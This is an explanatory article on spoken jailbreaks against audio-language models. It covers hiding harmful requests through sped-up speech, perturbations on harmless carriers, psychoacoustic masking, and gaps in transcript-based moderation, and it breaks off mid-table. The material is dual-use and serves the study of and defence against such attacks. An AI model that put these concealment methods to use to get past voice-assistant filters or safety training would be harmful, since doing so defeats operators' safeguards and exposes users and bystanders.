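# How spoken jailbreak prompts hide malicious intent behind sped-up speech, harmless recordings, sound effects and music

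## What is a spoken jailbreak, and who is meant not to notice it?

A spoken jailbreak is a sound recording that leads an AI model to give a response its safety training or its operator's rules forbid. It targets large audio-language models, which take sound as input and answer in text or speech. ChatGPT's voice mode runs on such models, and similar ones can run smart speakers, car assistants, telephone lines and information kiosks, many of which offer no way to type.

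In the simplest case, the attacker says the forbidden request aloud and adds something to the recording that gets the model to answer. Anyone in the room can hear what the attacker wants, and the request will probably appear in any transcript. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed four ways to hide that intent: speeding up the speech, or building the attack on a recording of harmless speech, sound effects or instrumental music. How well each works depends on whom the attacker needs to fool and how the model processes sound.

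### Two ways of building a model that takes in sound

The older design is a cascade of three separate programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's voice into text, a text language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply out. This is convenient for safety checks because the language model receives only the transcript, so a filter placed after the recogniser reads exactly what the model is about to answer. In its developer guide *Voice agents*, OpenAI suggests this chained pipeline to builders who want, for example, to run policy checks on the text before the model responds. But the transcript keeps only the words and loses tone, emphasis and background sounds such as a siren. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, reports that cascades generally do better on tasks that depend on the content of speech and struggle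 with tasks that need fine-grained perception of sound.

An end-to-end model processes speech without first transcribing it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three usual parts: an encoder, which turns the sound into numerical features; a projector, which converts those features into a form the language model can use alongside text; and the language model itself. Some models keep the features as continuous numbers, while others replace each short stretch of sound with an item from a fixed set of audio tokens, which loses detail. According to Luo and colleagues, continuous features preserve more of the voice but also give an attacker more to exploit. Researchers have not settled on a name for these models. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses "spoken language models" as a wider term that also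 covers models of speech alone.

A text filter can check speech in an end-to-end model only if the operator transcribes it with a separate speech recogniser. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, which handled text, images and sound in a single neural network. According to its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's, and blocked the reply if either transcript contained potentially harmful language.

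Transcript-based moderation of this kind has a built-in gap, because the filter checks the recogniser's transcript while the model responds to the sound itself. If the recogniser returns gibberish or an empty line, the filter is unlikely to block anything, and the model still receives the full recording. Even a good recogniser can cause the filter to miss more unsafe content. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark of automatic safety judges for spoken conversations, the sensitivity of a LLaMA-based text judge to unsafe content fell from 0.457 with exact transcripts to about 0.28 with transcripts from Whisper, a widely used recogniser. The unsafe part of a conversation may be only a few words long, so a small transcription error can remove it.

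An end-to-end model can behave much like a cascade. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) paired end-to-end models with cascades built on the same language model and compared their answers individually. On a news-sorting task, when the end-to-end model Ultravox and its matching cascade were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Billa also found a literal transcript emerging in the internal states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, another open model, though Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its cascade. An outside filter normally has no access to this internal transcript. The experiment also used ordinary speech and speech in background babble, not recordings made to deceive.

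The difference in design matters to attackers. Chen and colleagues took jailbreaks written for text models, converted them to speech with a synthesiser, and played the recordings to one cascaded and three end-to-end models. As scored by a classifier, the attempts succeeded 9.1% of the time on average against the end-to-end models, compared with 42.7% for the written versions against text models. Part of the gap arises because written jailbreaks are long and some speech encoders accept only a fixed length of audio, such as 30 seconds for Whisper. Still, reading a written jailbreak aloud is a poor way to attack an end-to-end model, which is why researchers turned to altering the sound.

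### Carrier and perturbation

Suppose a newspaper runs a voice quiz and instructs its model not to give the day's answer before evening. A reader records herself asking for the answer, and the model declines. She then adds a second signal to the recording, which sounds like a faint crackle, and the model gives the answer. The jailbreak consists of her original recording, called the carrier, and the perturbation, which is the signal she added to change how the model responds. An ordinary crackle would be very unlikely to have this effect, so attackers compute the signal to produce it.

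She could also have used a ten-second recording of rain as the carrier. It would contain no question, so the perturbation alone would have to steer the model to the answer.

A microphone turns changing air pressure into a voltage, and a computer records that voltage thousands of times a second. Each reading is a sample, and software commonly scales the samples to lie between -1 and 1. Zero is the resting level, and the peaks of loud sounds come close to the limits. Silence is a row of zeros. The code example in OpenAI's guide passes in 72,000 of them, which makes three seconds at 24,000 samples a second. To combine a carrier and a perturbation, a program adds them sample by sample. If a carrier sample is 0.30 and the matching perturbation sample is -0.02, the altered sample is 0.28. Chen and colleagues keep every sum between -1 and 1 so that the result remains valid audio. The samples give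 the height of the wave at each instant but don't label words or meaning, which matters when someone tries to keep a perturbation "small" by capping how far any sample may move.

### Three audiences

An attacker may want to hide the purpose of a recording from a person within earshot, an automated filter, or the model's own safety training. The person can hear the recording and has some expectation of what people normally play to a voice assistant. The filter often receives only text. Safety training doesn't literally notice anything, because it isn't a separate check. Developers train the model until it usually refuses harmful requests, and an attacker gets past that training when the model answers one anyway.

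Companies treat the filter and the training as separate layers. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that became ChatGPT's default in July 2026. It reports that red teamers, people who attack a system on its maker's behalf, tested the models' safety training with no system-level protections in place. They tried audio-specific perturbations, among other things. The finished product adds checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation. When these checks flag something, the system can interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in more serious cases, end the call.

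A recording can get past any one of the three and fail with the others. The quiz reader's crackle worked on the model, but anyone in the room could still hear her question, and a recogniser could still transcribe it. Chen and colleagues criticise AdvWave, an earlier attack, for the same weakness. Its added signal resembled everyday background noise but followed a spoken harmful request, so a listener could easily tell what the recording was for. A transcript filter should find no words in a recording of rain, but a bystander may wonder why someone is playing it to a voice assistant, and rain alone gives a model no reason to break a rule.

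People and transcript filters also miss different things. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) collected cases that a listener would react to at once but that the words alone do not reveal, such as a scream or a child's voice saying something sexual. Their filter therefore checks both the waveform and the transcript. A transcript filter may, however, catch very fast speech that a listener cannot follow, if the recogniser can still transcribe it.

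How often a filter catches harmful requests is also a poor guide to how often the model refuses them. When OpenAI converted its written safety tests for GPT-4o into speech, the model's answers were safe in 99% of cases with text and 100% with audio. But Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they tried complied with harmful requests more often when they were spoken than when they were written, and they suspect that developers had done the safety training mainly on text. These were plain requests with no perturbation. A filter with a perfect transcript would have judged the spoken and written versions alike, even though most of the models treated them differently.

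### The attacker as user and the attacker as bystander

Whether a spoken jailbreak needs to be hidden from human listeners depends on who is attacking. Chen and colleagues use the term "strong adversary" for an attacker who controls the whole spoken prompt. This is usually the user, who wants instructions the model would refuse to give and can record, edit and upload whatever audio seems likely to get them. Every earlier audio jailbreak that Chen and colleagues reviewed assumed this kind of attacker. A strong adversary can be alone with the model and so doesn't need to hide the prompt from other people, though a filter may still block it and a colleague might overhear.

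The weak adversary can only add sound after another person's prompt, without knowing in advance what that person will say or for how long. The user is the victim. Chen and colleagues imagine a malicious member of the household, or a hijacked device, playing a sound just after someone has spoken to a smart speaker. They imagine the same attack on a voice assistant in a meeting room and at a public information kiosk with a portable loudspeaker nearby. The sound has to work after almost any question and after a gap of uncertain length, while the user, who is the person most likely to object, can hear it. A long silence before the reply could also make the user suspicious. Chen and colleagues estimate that the total delay can stay under two seconds, which they take as the longest users will tolerate.

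The experiments gave the two attackers different goals. The strong adversary succeeded if a classifier judged the model's answer harmful. In the main tests, the weak adversary tried to make the model answer an everyday question with one fixed, rude refusal, so that the legitimate user got no help. That also breaks an operator's rules, but making a model useless is probably easier than getting dangerous instructions out of it. The two attackers' success rates should not be compared directly, because they measure different things.

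Some would not call the second case a jailbreak. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), reserves that word for attacks by the system's primary user, and uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through outside material that the model takes in. By those definitions, the weak adversary's attack is closer to injection. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, by a different team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), groups AudioJailbreak with attacks that assume full access to the user's speech and have little need of stealth. That description fits the strong adversary but not the weak one, who cannot alter the user's words and can only add sound after them. The paper's own third-party attacker tampers with material the user has asked the model to process, such as a meeting recording or a video soundtrack, whereas the weak adversary's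 sound arrives by the same route as the user's spoken instructions.

### Where the four kinds of concealment come from

Chen, Song and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2025. They wanted to keep a victim in the room from noticing the attack, and reasoned that speech, sound effects and music, the main components of audio, could each hide it. One kind of concealment keeps the spoken instruction but speeds it up so that it is hard to follow. The other three drop the instruction and start from other audio: an innocent question about the planets, birdsong or car horns, or music without lyrics. For comparison, they also tested a version with no concealment, which they call Base.

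Researchers had already hidden perturbations in songs and shaped them to resemble environmental noise, to make speech recognisers transcribe the wrong words. In AudioJailbreak, Chen, Song and colleagues applied the idea to models that answer speech, left out the singing, and added harmless speech and speeding up. Much of the earlier work tried to make the added signal inaudible, but in AudioJailbreak listeners may hear it as long as they don't realise what it is for.

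## Why does a small perturbation not hide the request?

People who alter a recording to fool a machine usually change it as little as possible so that nobody notices the tampering. This does little to hide a forbidden request in a spoken jailbreak, because a listener can understand the request without noticing the tampering, and smaller changes leave it clearer.

### Two measures of size

The usual limit is a perturbation bound, which caps how far any one sample may move. If δᵢ (delta) stands for the change to sample number i and ε (epsilon) for the bound, every sample must satisfy

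|δᵢ| ≤ ε

The bars mean that only the size of the change counts, not its direction. In most research on inputs that mislead a model, the goal is to keep the largest of these changes small, according to *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). If samples range from -1 to 1, then with a bound of 0.02, a carrier sample of 0.30 can end up anywhere between 0.28 and 0.32.

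The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two sounds as wholes. The power of a sound is the average of its squared samples, and the square root of the power is its root-mean-square level, or RMS level. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, calculate the ratio in decibels as

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of carrier ÷ power of perturbation)

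The carrier-to-perturbation ratio in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(carrier RMS level / perturbation RMS level). At 0 decibels the two sounds are equally strong. At 20 decibels the carrier's RMS level is ten times the perturbation's, and below zero the perturbation is stronger.

A bound on the perturbation's amplitude guarantees a minimum ratio of speech to perturbation. If a speech recording has an RMS level of 0.1 and the bound is 0.02, the perturbation's RMS level can't exceed 0.02, because none of its samples can. The speech is therefore at least five times as strong, a ratio of about 14 decibels (20 × log₁₀ 5). With a bound of 0.002, the speech is at least fifty times as strong, or about 34 decibels.

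The ratio falls to these minimums only if every sample of the perturbation is at the limit. If the samples are spread evenly between -0.02 and 0.02, the ratio is nearly 19 decibels. However, these figures are averages over the whole recording, and speech varies in loudness while a perturbation can stay equally strong throughout. During a soft consonant with a level of only 0.02, the looser bound guarantees just 0 decibels, so the perturbation could mask a few faint sounds even when the average ratio is high. The tighter bound still guarantees 20 decibels there.

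### How much noise can a listener put up with?

People can follow speech through far more noise than either bound allows. In *Relationships Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Listening Accuracy and Effort*, Wiggins, Stacey and colleagues (2025) played short, simple sentences in steady noise to 67 adults, 25 of whom reported some hearing loss. The participants listened at home through their own loudspeakers and repeated aloud what they heard, at six signal-to-noise ratios from -8 to +20 decibels. Wiggins and colleagues concluded that the share of keywords people get right is a sensitive measure only in adverse conditions, and that listening effort should also be considered at moderate ratios above 0. As the noise grew, effort ratings worsened before scores did, so people may still be able to follow speech that they find tiring.

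Other tests measure the ratio at which people catch half the words. For Dutch sentences in steady noise, the norm for young people with normal hearing is -5.5 decibels, according to *NAL-NL2 Prescriptive Targets for Bone Conduction Devices*. At that ratio the noise is almost twice as strong as the speech. *Development and validation of a sentence-in-noise test for signal-to-noise ratio loss* describes two South African tests in which listeners with moderate to severe hearing loss needed up to +3.5 decibels to catch half the keywords, compared with -1 for those with normal hearing.

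The looser bound in the example keeps the speech at least 14 decibels above the added signal, about 10 more than even those listeners need. That is close to the ratio of about 15 decibels that *Differences in Speech Recognition Between Children with Attention Deficits and Typically Developed* gives as comfortable for listening to speech, at which noise is too weak to affect understanding. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* cites +4 decibels as the most common ratio when older people with hearing loss listen to speech in noisy places. At 34 decibels, the added signal is ten times weaker than at 14.

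These tests used ordinary noise, and a computed perturbation might interfere with speech more. *Effects of low-pass filtering on English speech-in-noise recognition* explains that speech is harder to follow the more another sound overlaps with it in time and frequency. But Wiggins and colleagues matched their noise to the frequencies of the sentences to mask them well. A perturbation would have to mask speech much better than that noise to make up a difference of 10 decibels or more. Real requests may also contain rarer words than the test sentences did, which would reduce the difference somewhat.

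### A change nobody hears and an intent nobody hears

The reader who wants the answer to the newspaper's voice quiz starts with a recording of herself asking for it. If she sets the bound at zero, the altered recording is identical to the original, and everyone in the room hears her question. If she raises the bound to 0.002, no sample can move by more than that, so people still hear her question, perhaps with a trace of hiss. At 0.02, they may hear a crackle behind it. Tightening the bound makes her request harder to hide from people, because it brings the altered recording closer to the original, in which she asks the question plainly.

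A tight bound can still hide the fact that she altered the recording, because a bystander who has never heard the original has little chance of spotting a faint change. But he will still understand from the recording that she wants the quiz answer.

Chen and colleagues likewise argue that limiting the size of a perturbation is not enough to hide the request, and listeners in their study judged most of the unconcealed jailbreaks harmful. The argument depends on the carrier containing the request, not on how clever the perturbation is or which model it targets.

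### Why small changes were enough against speech recognisers

Earlier attacks on speech recognisers started from harmless recordings. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings of people speaking and chose ten wrong phrases for each. They altered the recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, transcribed them as those phrases, and they succeeded every time. A person still heard the original sentence, perhaps with a little noise.

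Carlini and Wagner compared the largest sample of the added noise with the largest sample of the carrier. On average, the noise peak was 31 decibels lower, roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. This measure compares peaks, whereas a signal-to-noise ratio compares overall levels. If the speech in the worked example has a peak of 0.5, a perturbation at the looser bound is 28 decibels lower on their scale, but the signal-to-noise ratio may be only 14 decibels. Their 31 decibels therefore can't be compared directly with the results of listening tests.

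Schönherr and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a command to a voice assistant, such as placing an order, in an ordinary sentence broadcast on radio or television. A small perturbation suits this attacker because the audience must still hear the ordinary sentence. But when a jailbreak recording speaks the harmful request itself, a small perturbation leaves that request audible.

Schönherr and colleagues tested what people hear in such recordings. They hid commands in spoken sentences so that Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, transcribed the command instead of the sentence. Then 22 listeners with headphones in a soundproofed room typed what they heard, replaying each clip as often as they liked. Their word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct text) was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones. None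 of the listeners were native English speakers and the sentences were hard, which helps explain the errors on the originals.

The listeners did not recognise the hidden commands. The only words they typed that matched a command were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which were also in the original sentence. Nobody recognised any speech in the clips that contained only the added signal, without the carrier. So the signal became words only when the recogniser processed it, and the carrier was not masking quiet speech.

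The result of 12.59% against 12.61% suggests that people would understand an altered request as well as the original. That is excellent for an attacker whose carrier is harmless, but bad for one whose carrier is the harmful request. The listeners typed out ordinary sentences, but there is no obvious reason why a forbidden request would be harder to hear.

Carlini and Wagner also made DeepSpeech transcribe nothing from recordings of speech. That could help an attacker get past a filter that reads transcripts, but anyone in the room would still hear the speaker.

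### Hiding a signal below the hearing threshold

A bound applies equally to every sample, but people hear some changes better than others. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. A faint whistle may be obvious during a pause but inaudible while a violin plays a similar note. MP3 compression uses this effect to save space, estimating which parts of a recording nobody would hear and discarding them. Schönherr and colleagues, and later Qin and colleagues, put their perturbations into those parts.

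The method starts with a model of hearing. It divides the carrier into short overlapping stretches and measures how much power each one has at each frequency. Strong peaks act as maskers. Around each masker, the model raises the level that another sound must reach before a person can hear it. It also includes the threshold in quiet, the faintest sound that people can hear when nothing else is playing. Together these give a masking threshold for every frequency in every stretch, and the perturbation should be inaudible if

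power of perturbation at a frequency ≤ masking threshold at that frequency

holds everywhere. The perturbation can then be fairly strong where the carrier is loud, as long as it is very weak elsewhere. Qin and colleagues dropped the cap on individual samples at this stage.

This also makes the signal-to-noise ratio a poor guide to what people notice. When Schönherr and colleagues kept most strictly to the hearing thresholds, the ratio was 19.38 decibels, while a looser version had a better ratio of 21.76. Yet listeners rated the sound quality of the strict version slightly higher on average, although the difference was not statistically reliable. They rated both versions above one that ignored the thresholds and had a ratio of 15.88.

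Qin and colleagues give the best evidence that masking can hide the tampering. They altered 1,000 sentences from audiobooks, and the recogniser Lingvo transcribed every one as the sentence they had chosen. They ran listening tests on 100 of these with 80 people online. When people heard a single clip, 23% said that a masked version contained noise, compared with 19% for untouched clips and 66% for recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between masked and untouched clips could easily be chance.

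Listeners did somewhat better when they could compare two clips. Given an untouched clip and a masked one, they picked the untouched clip as more natural 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They judged these pairs identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that were identical. A bystander normally hears only one version, so the single-clip test is closer to a real attack.

The method works less well when the sound travels through the air. Qin and colleagues also made versions meant to survive a room's echoes, but they tested them only in simulated rooms. Even with masking, 83% of listeners noticed noise in these versions, compared with 6% for untouched clips. An attacker who plays sound from a loudspeaker next to the victim may therefore be unable to keep the perturbation inaudible.

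Even perfect masking would hide only the perturbation and leave the quiz reader's question audible. The hearing model calculates its thresholds from the carrier, which here is her spoken question. Her voice can mask the perturbation only while it is loud enough for people to hear, so they also hear the words she needs to hide.

### Turning the perturbation up

If a quiet perturbation leaves the request clear, she might try a loud one. In the listening tests, people with normal hearing caught half the words when the speech was between 1 and 5.5 decibels quieter than the noise. For speech at an RMS level of 0.1, the perturbation would need a level of about 0.11 to 0.19, roughly six to nine times the looser bound's maximum. Half the words may still be too many, since a bystander who catches "quiz" and "answer" can guess the rest. People would also notice a burst of noise louder than her own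 voice.

The model, too, may need to understand the request. Chen and colleagues met this problem when they looked for a universal perturbation, a single signal that would work with many different spoken requests. The signal was meant to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase that matched the request, so the model had to pick up the request from the speech. They capped the perturbation in these tests to preserve the request rather than hide it, because too strong a signal would damage the speech and break the link between the request and the answer.

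The attacker would have to find a noise level at which the model can still recognize the words but people can't. Listening tests on people can't show whether such a level exists for a given model. Models do miss words when the sound gets worse. When Qin and colleagues added simulated room echo to otherwise unaltered recordings, Lingvo's word error rate rose from 4.47% to 15.42%. They tested echo rather than noise, and Lingvo is a different kind of system, so the result gives only a rough idea of how easily noise would make a model miss words.

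Schönherr and colleagues describe an earlier attack, hidden voice commands, which produced noise-like audio that speech recognisers took for commands but most people could not understand. They add that the odd noise might make an attentive listener suspicious. The attack worked on an older generation of recognisers, and people failed to understand its recordings because they were very different from normal speech. A tight bound on changes to the carrier rules out such a large difference. Speeding up the speech is another attempt to exploit a difference between human and machine listening, and it too changes the recording far more than a small bound would permit.

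A perturbation can drown out the spoken request without spoiling the attack if the model doesn't need to hear the request. Chen and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each recording and set the loudness cap so high that it had little effect. They aimed each perturbation at a particular answer, so the perturbation itself could steer the model there. Such a perturbation may be loud, but it doesn't have to be, because the computation searches for a signal that works, whatever its volume. If the perturbation can lead the model to the answer by itself, the attacker has little reason to keep the spoken request and can start from a harmless recording.

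### Where a bound does help

Suppose the quiz reader replaces her question with a recording of someone asking which planet is the largest. She now wants bystanders to understand every word, because the innocent question explains why she is talking to the machine. A tight bound on the perturbation keeps those words clear. Masking can too, and listeners in Schönherr and colleagues' test understood the altered speech as well as the originals. The attacker is back in the position of someone attacking a speech recogniser, because people may hear the carrier but must not discover what the perturbation is for.

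A tight bound also limits what the perturbation can achieve, and a harmless carrier requires it to achieve more. In Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, the perturbation averaged 31 decibels below the carrier for speech, but only 20 below for clips of classical music, which had no words to alter. When they packed in as much text as DeepSpeech could produce, it averaged 18 below. Steering a language model towards a whole answer is a different task, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they do suggest that to achieve more, a perturbation will have to be louder.

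Music and birdsong have no words to preserve, so the altered recording only has to sound like the original. Schönherr and colleagues found it much easier to conceal a perturbation in music than in speech. Listeners often rated the altered versions of one of their birdsong recordings about as highly as the original.

Chen and colleagues set no effective limit on the size of the perturbation when they used harmless recordings as carriers. They acknowledge that the added signal may sound unnatural, and suggest that later attacks could keep it below the hearing threshold. A bystander would then hear only someone asking about the planets.

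## What does speeding up speech do to a listener and to a machine?

The quiz reader could leave her question in the recording and play it too fast for anyone in the room to follow, but this only helps her if the model can still recognize the words. Hearing scientists have spent decades measuring how fast speech can get before people stop understanding it. There is less evidence on machines, and much of it suggests that they also have difficulty with fast speech.

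### What happens to the sound

The simplest way to speed up a recording is to play its samples at a faster rate. At double speed, every sound and pause lasts half as long. The average syllable in American English lasts about 200 milliseconds, according to Greenberg (2022) in *Speech Rhythm and the Brain*, so it shrinks to about 100. Each vibration of the voice also takes half as long, which doubles every frequency and raises the voice by an octave. This is why voices sound high-pitched on a record played too fast.

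Time compression shortens a recording without raising the pitch. A vowel is a short wave that repeats, almost unchanged, a hundred or more times a second. A program can cut the recording into short overlapping pieces, leave some out and blend the rest together. If it drops half the repetitions, the vowel lasts half as long, but the remaining waves keep their original length, so the pitch stays the same. Podcast players speed up speech in a similar way. Uniform compression shortens the pauses in the same proportion as the words.

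People who talk fast run their sounds together and sometimes drop them, whereas a program that compresses speech shortens every sound equally. *Implicit learning and individual differences in speech recognition* notes that naturally fast speech is therefore harder to follow than compressed speech at a similar rate.

The arithmetic for words is simple:

new speaking rate = original speaking rate × speed factor

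A recording of someone speaking English at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute reaches 300 when played at double speed. Instead of the speed factor, many papers give its inverse, the fraction of the original duration that remains. A recording compressed to 0.35 of its length plays about 2.9 times as fast.

A speed factor means little without the original rate. Listeners in *Implicit learning* heard sentences compressed to 0.35 of their length, or 269 words a minute, so the speaker must have started at about 94, which is very slow. Syllables per second are a better measure. At 200 milliseconds per syllable, ordinary American English runs at about five syllables a second, excluding pauses, and ten at double speed.

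### Where people stop understanding

Moderately speeding up speech does little harm to a listener's comprehension. *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* (Ghitza, 2014) reviews earlier experiments in which listeners understood speech perfectly at smaller speedups. Their comprehension declined sharply once speech was more than about three times as fast as the original, and they got over half the words wrong.

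Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, measured how well people recognize words as speech gets faster. They played everyday Dutch sentences to 14 adults aged 20 to 25, who listened through headphones in quiet and repeated each sentence aloud. At the original rate of 2.5 syllables a second, all of the participants repeated every keyword correctly. On average, they got 99.8% of keywords right at 6.6 syllables a second and 41.9% at 15.6.

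The last condition played the sentences six times as fast as the original, but the original speaker was unusually slow because the sentences were designed for testing people with cochlear implants. Compared with ordinary English at five syllables a second, 15.6 syllables a second is about three times as fast, which agrees fairly well with the usual limit of about three. In other studies that Gransier and colleagues cite, young adults catch half of compressed speech at 11 to 16 syllables a second.

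Individual listeners also vary widely around the average. At the fastest rate, one listener caught 12.5% of the keywords and another caught 84.4%, so an attacker who can't choose the bystanders shouldn't rely on the average to predict how much they will understand. In *The recognition of time-compressed speech as a function of age*, middle-aged and older listeners recognised compressed speech less accurately than younger ones, whether they used cochlear implants or heard a simulation of one.

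In *Effects of Various Extents of High-Frequency Hearing Loss on Speech Recognition*, people with and without hearing loss scored lower in noise than in quiet at any given compression. Listeners would therefore probably score lower in a kitchen with the radio on than they did with headphones. The perturbation in a jailbreak may also make the speech harder for a listener to understand.

Someone who hears sped-up speech played to a smart speaker may wonder about it even without catching a word. That person might still rate its meaning "unclear", as some listeners in Chen and colleagues' study did.

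### Practice, pauses and a second hearing

Listeners adapt to sped-up speech within 10 to 20 sentences, even when the sentences are compressed to as little as 35% of their original length, according to *On-line plasticity in spoken sentence comprehension*. In *Perceptual adjustment to time-compressed Speech*, Pallier, Sebastián-Gallés and colleagues found that practice with compressed Catalan helped bilingual listeners understand compressed Spanish, and vice versa. The benefit carried over even for people who spoke only one of the languages, so it can't have come from learning particular words.

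Longer practice adds to this. Banai and Lavner (2012), in *Perceptual Learning of Time-Compressed Speech*, tested two groups of non-native Hebrew speakers twice, 10 to 14 days apart, and the group given five practice sessions in between improved significantly more. A colleague who sits next to someone trying dozens of recordings may get plenty of practice, unlike a bystander who hears a single request.

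Inserting silence into sped-up speech can make it easier to understand. Ghitza and Greenberg (2009), in *On the Possible Role of Brain Rhythms in Speech Perception*, compressed 96 synthetic sentences to a third of their length, and listeners understood fewer than half the words. Ghitza and Greenberg then cut the compressed sound into 40-millisecond fragments and put a silent gap after each one. Listeners did best with regular gaps of 80 milliseconds, understanding many more words even though the fragments still played at three times the original speed. Each fragment and its gap together lasted 120 milliseconds, as long as that piece of speech had lasted before compression. Listeners understood less when the gaps were longer or irregular.

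Gransier and colleagues found a similar benefit with everyday sentences. They added 100 milliseconds of silence after each syllable in their fastest recordings, which lowered the rate from 15.6 syllables a second to 6.1. Scores rose by about 23 points on average, though some fell. Listeners still did worse than they had at 6.6 syllables a second without added silence, when their scores were near perfect.

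Ghitza proposes that the gaps help because the brain takes in speech in step with its own rhythm, which can follow syllables only up to a certain rate. He had eight students listen to phone numbers and type the last four digits. He again chopped the compressed speech into pieces, at speeds up to eight times the original. At every speed, the students could reliably take in at most nine pieces a second, each holding about one syllable's worth of speech, which supports the idea of a fixed limit. Gransier and colleagues are more cautious, and point out that the gaps might instead give the brain more time to process each sound, or make the start of each syllable easier to detect. Under all three explanations, the compressed sound still contains information that a listener doesn't have time to use.

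Replaying a recording or knowing its topic ought to help a listener too. Ghitza and Greenberg chose sentences whose words give few clues to one another, so their listeners lacked the help a bystander would have if he already suspected that the reader was after the quiz answer. But neither they nor Gransier and colleagues measured how much such a hint would add, and Ghitza's students heard each phone number only once. *Rapid but specific perceptual learning partially explains individual differences* did vary repetition, to study learning. It reports that what people learn from a short exposure lasts but is rather specific, so getting used to one fast recording may not help much with a very different one.

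### Why a machine might keep up

A model's speech encoder does not have to finish processing one syllable before the next arrives, because the audio is stored as numbers and the program can take as long as it needs. Suppose an encoder measures the sound every 10 milliseconds. It gets 20 measurements from an ordinary syllable and 10 from the same syllable at double speed. Ten may still be enough to tell "quiz" from "quit". If the compression preserved the pitch, the frequencies in each measurement also look much like those in ordinary speech.

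If speech is sped up enough, the encoder gets too few readings of each sound. A short consonant might get two or three at normal speed but only one when compressed, so it blurs into its neighbours. The encoder was also trained on recordings of people talking at natural speeds. Very fast speech contains patterns that were rare or absent in those recordings, and the encoder may not treat them as the same words.

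Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, tested this on several kinds of speech recogniser. They stretched and compressed recordings by up to four times and counted the errors. The recognisers did best at normal speed and worst at the extremes, and compression hurt them more than stretching did. The curve for people has the same shape. Adolfi and colleagues note that any system would struggle at similar speeds if the useful information in speech is in the same places for all of them, so the similarity need not mean that the machines work as people do.

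The recognisers differed from people in one respect, which was that inserted silence helps human listeners recover but made every recogniser worse. Their performance fell as the gaps grew longer, at every setting Adolfi and colleagues tried. So although the encoder can keep what a listener loses, the reverse also happens.

### How accurately do machines transcribe fast speech?

Good speech recognisers are close to human accuracy at ordinary speeds. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced Whisper and compared it with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The transcribers who worked without computer assistance were more accurate than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point.

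Even a modest increase in speed can undo that. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded three researchers, from Australia, India and China, talking about papers on language technology, and played the recordings to three leading recognisers at normal speed and at 1.5 times. On the Australian speech, the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper service rose from 18.2% to 26.0%, that of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 8.6% to 20.8%, and that of CrisperWhisper, the best of the three at normal speed, from 5.1% to 25.6%. All three also got clearly worse on the Indian speech, though their error rates at the higher speed were lower, between 14.8% and 17.1%. For both speakers, speeding up the speech raised error rates more than white noise added in a separate test.

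People would probably follow most ordinary speech at that speed, which is about 7.5 syllables a second and not far above the 6.6 at which Gransier and colleagues' listeners missed almost nothing. The comparison puts the machines at a disadvantage, because they were tested on jargon and varied accents while the people heard clear, simple sentences. Three speakers is also a very small sample. Still, the comparison gives no sign that recognisers handle moderately fast speech better than people do.

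Whether a request would get through at an error rate of 26% depends on which words go wrong. Jin and colleagues found that function words, such as articles and prepositions, made up the largest group of mistakes by Whisper's smallest version, and a question usually still makes sense without them. But the technical terms they checked had an average error rate of 45.8%, against 7.6% for grammatical words, so a request that depends on one unusual noun could lose that noun.

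How a program speeds up speech also matters. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) used plain fast and slow playback, which changes the pitch along with the speed, and errors rose in both cases. *AIx Speed* (2024) describes a system that varies the speed within a recording to suit what a recogniser can handle. The paper reports that the system made audiobook speech 1.3 times as fast on average, with a word error rate of 12.96%, lower than when the same recordings played at a constant 1.3 times speed.

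The recogniser made fewer word errors on the system's faster version of non-native speakers' English than on the original. The 2024 paper took this as a hint that the method could make such speech easier to understand. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, says that only a study with human listeners could establish that. An attacker likewise can't tell from the quality of a machine transcript whether people will understand a recording.

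### Changing only the speed of a harmful question

A model that recognises fast speech may still refuse a harmful request. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the speed alone affects refusal. They used a synthetic voice to read out 4,700 harmful questions, then made a version of each recording at half speed and another at 1.5 times speed, without changing the pitch or adding any computed perturbation. They tried each recording once on each model. An attempt counted as a success if the answer was longer than 50 words and Llama Guard 3, a model that checks whether text is safe, classified it as harmful.

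The table gives the results for the 2,497 questions that Cheng and colleagues classed as explicit. They tested GPT-4o on only 262 of these because it cost more to test. The last two columns show the change from normal speed, in percentage points.

| Model | Success at normal speed | Change at half speed | Change at 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +2.8 | −2.6 |
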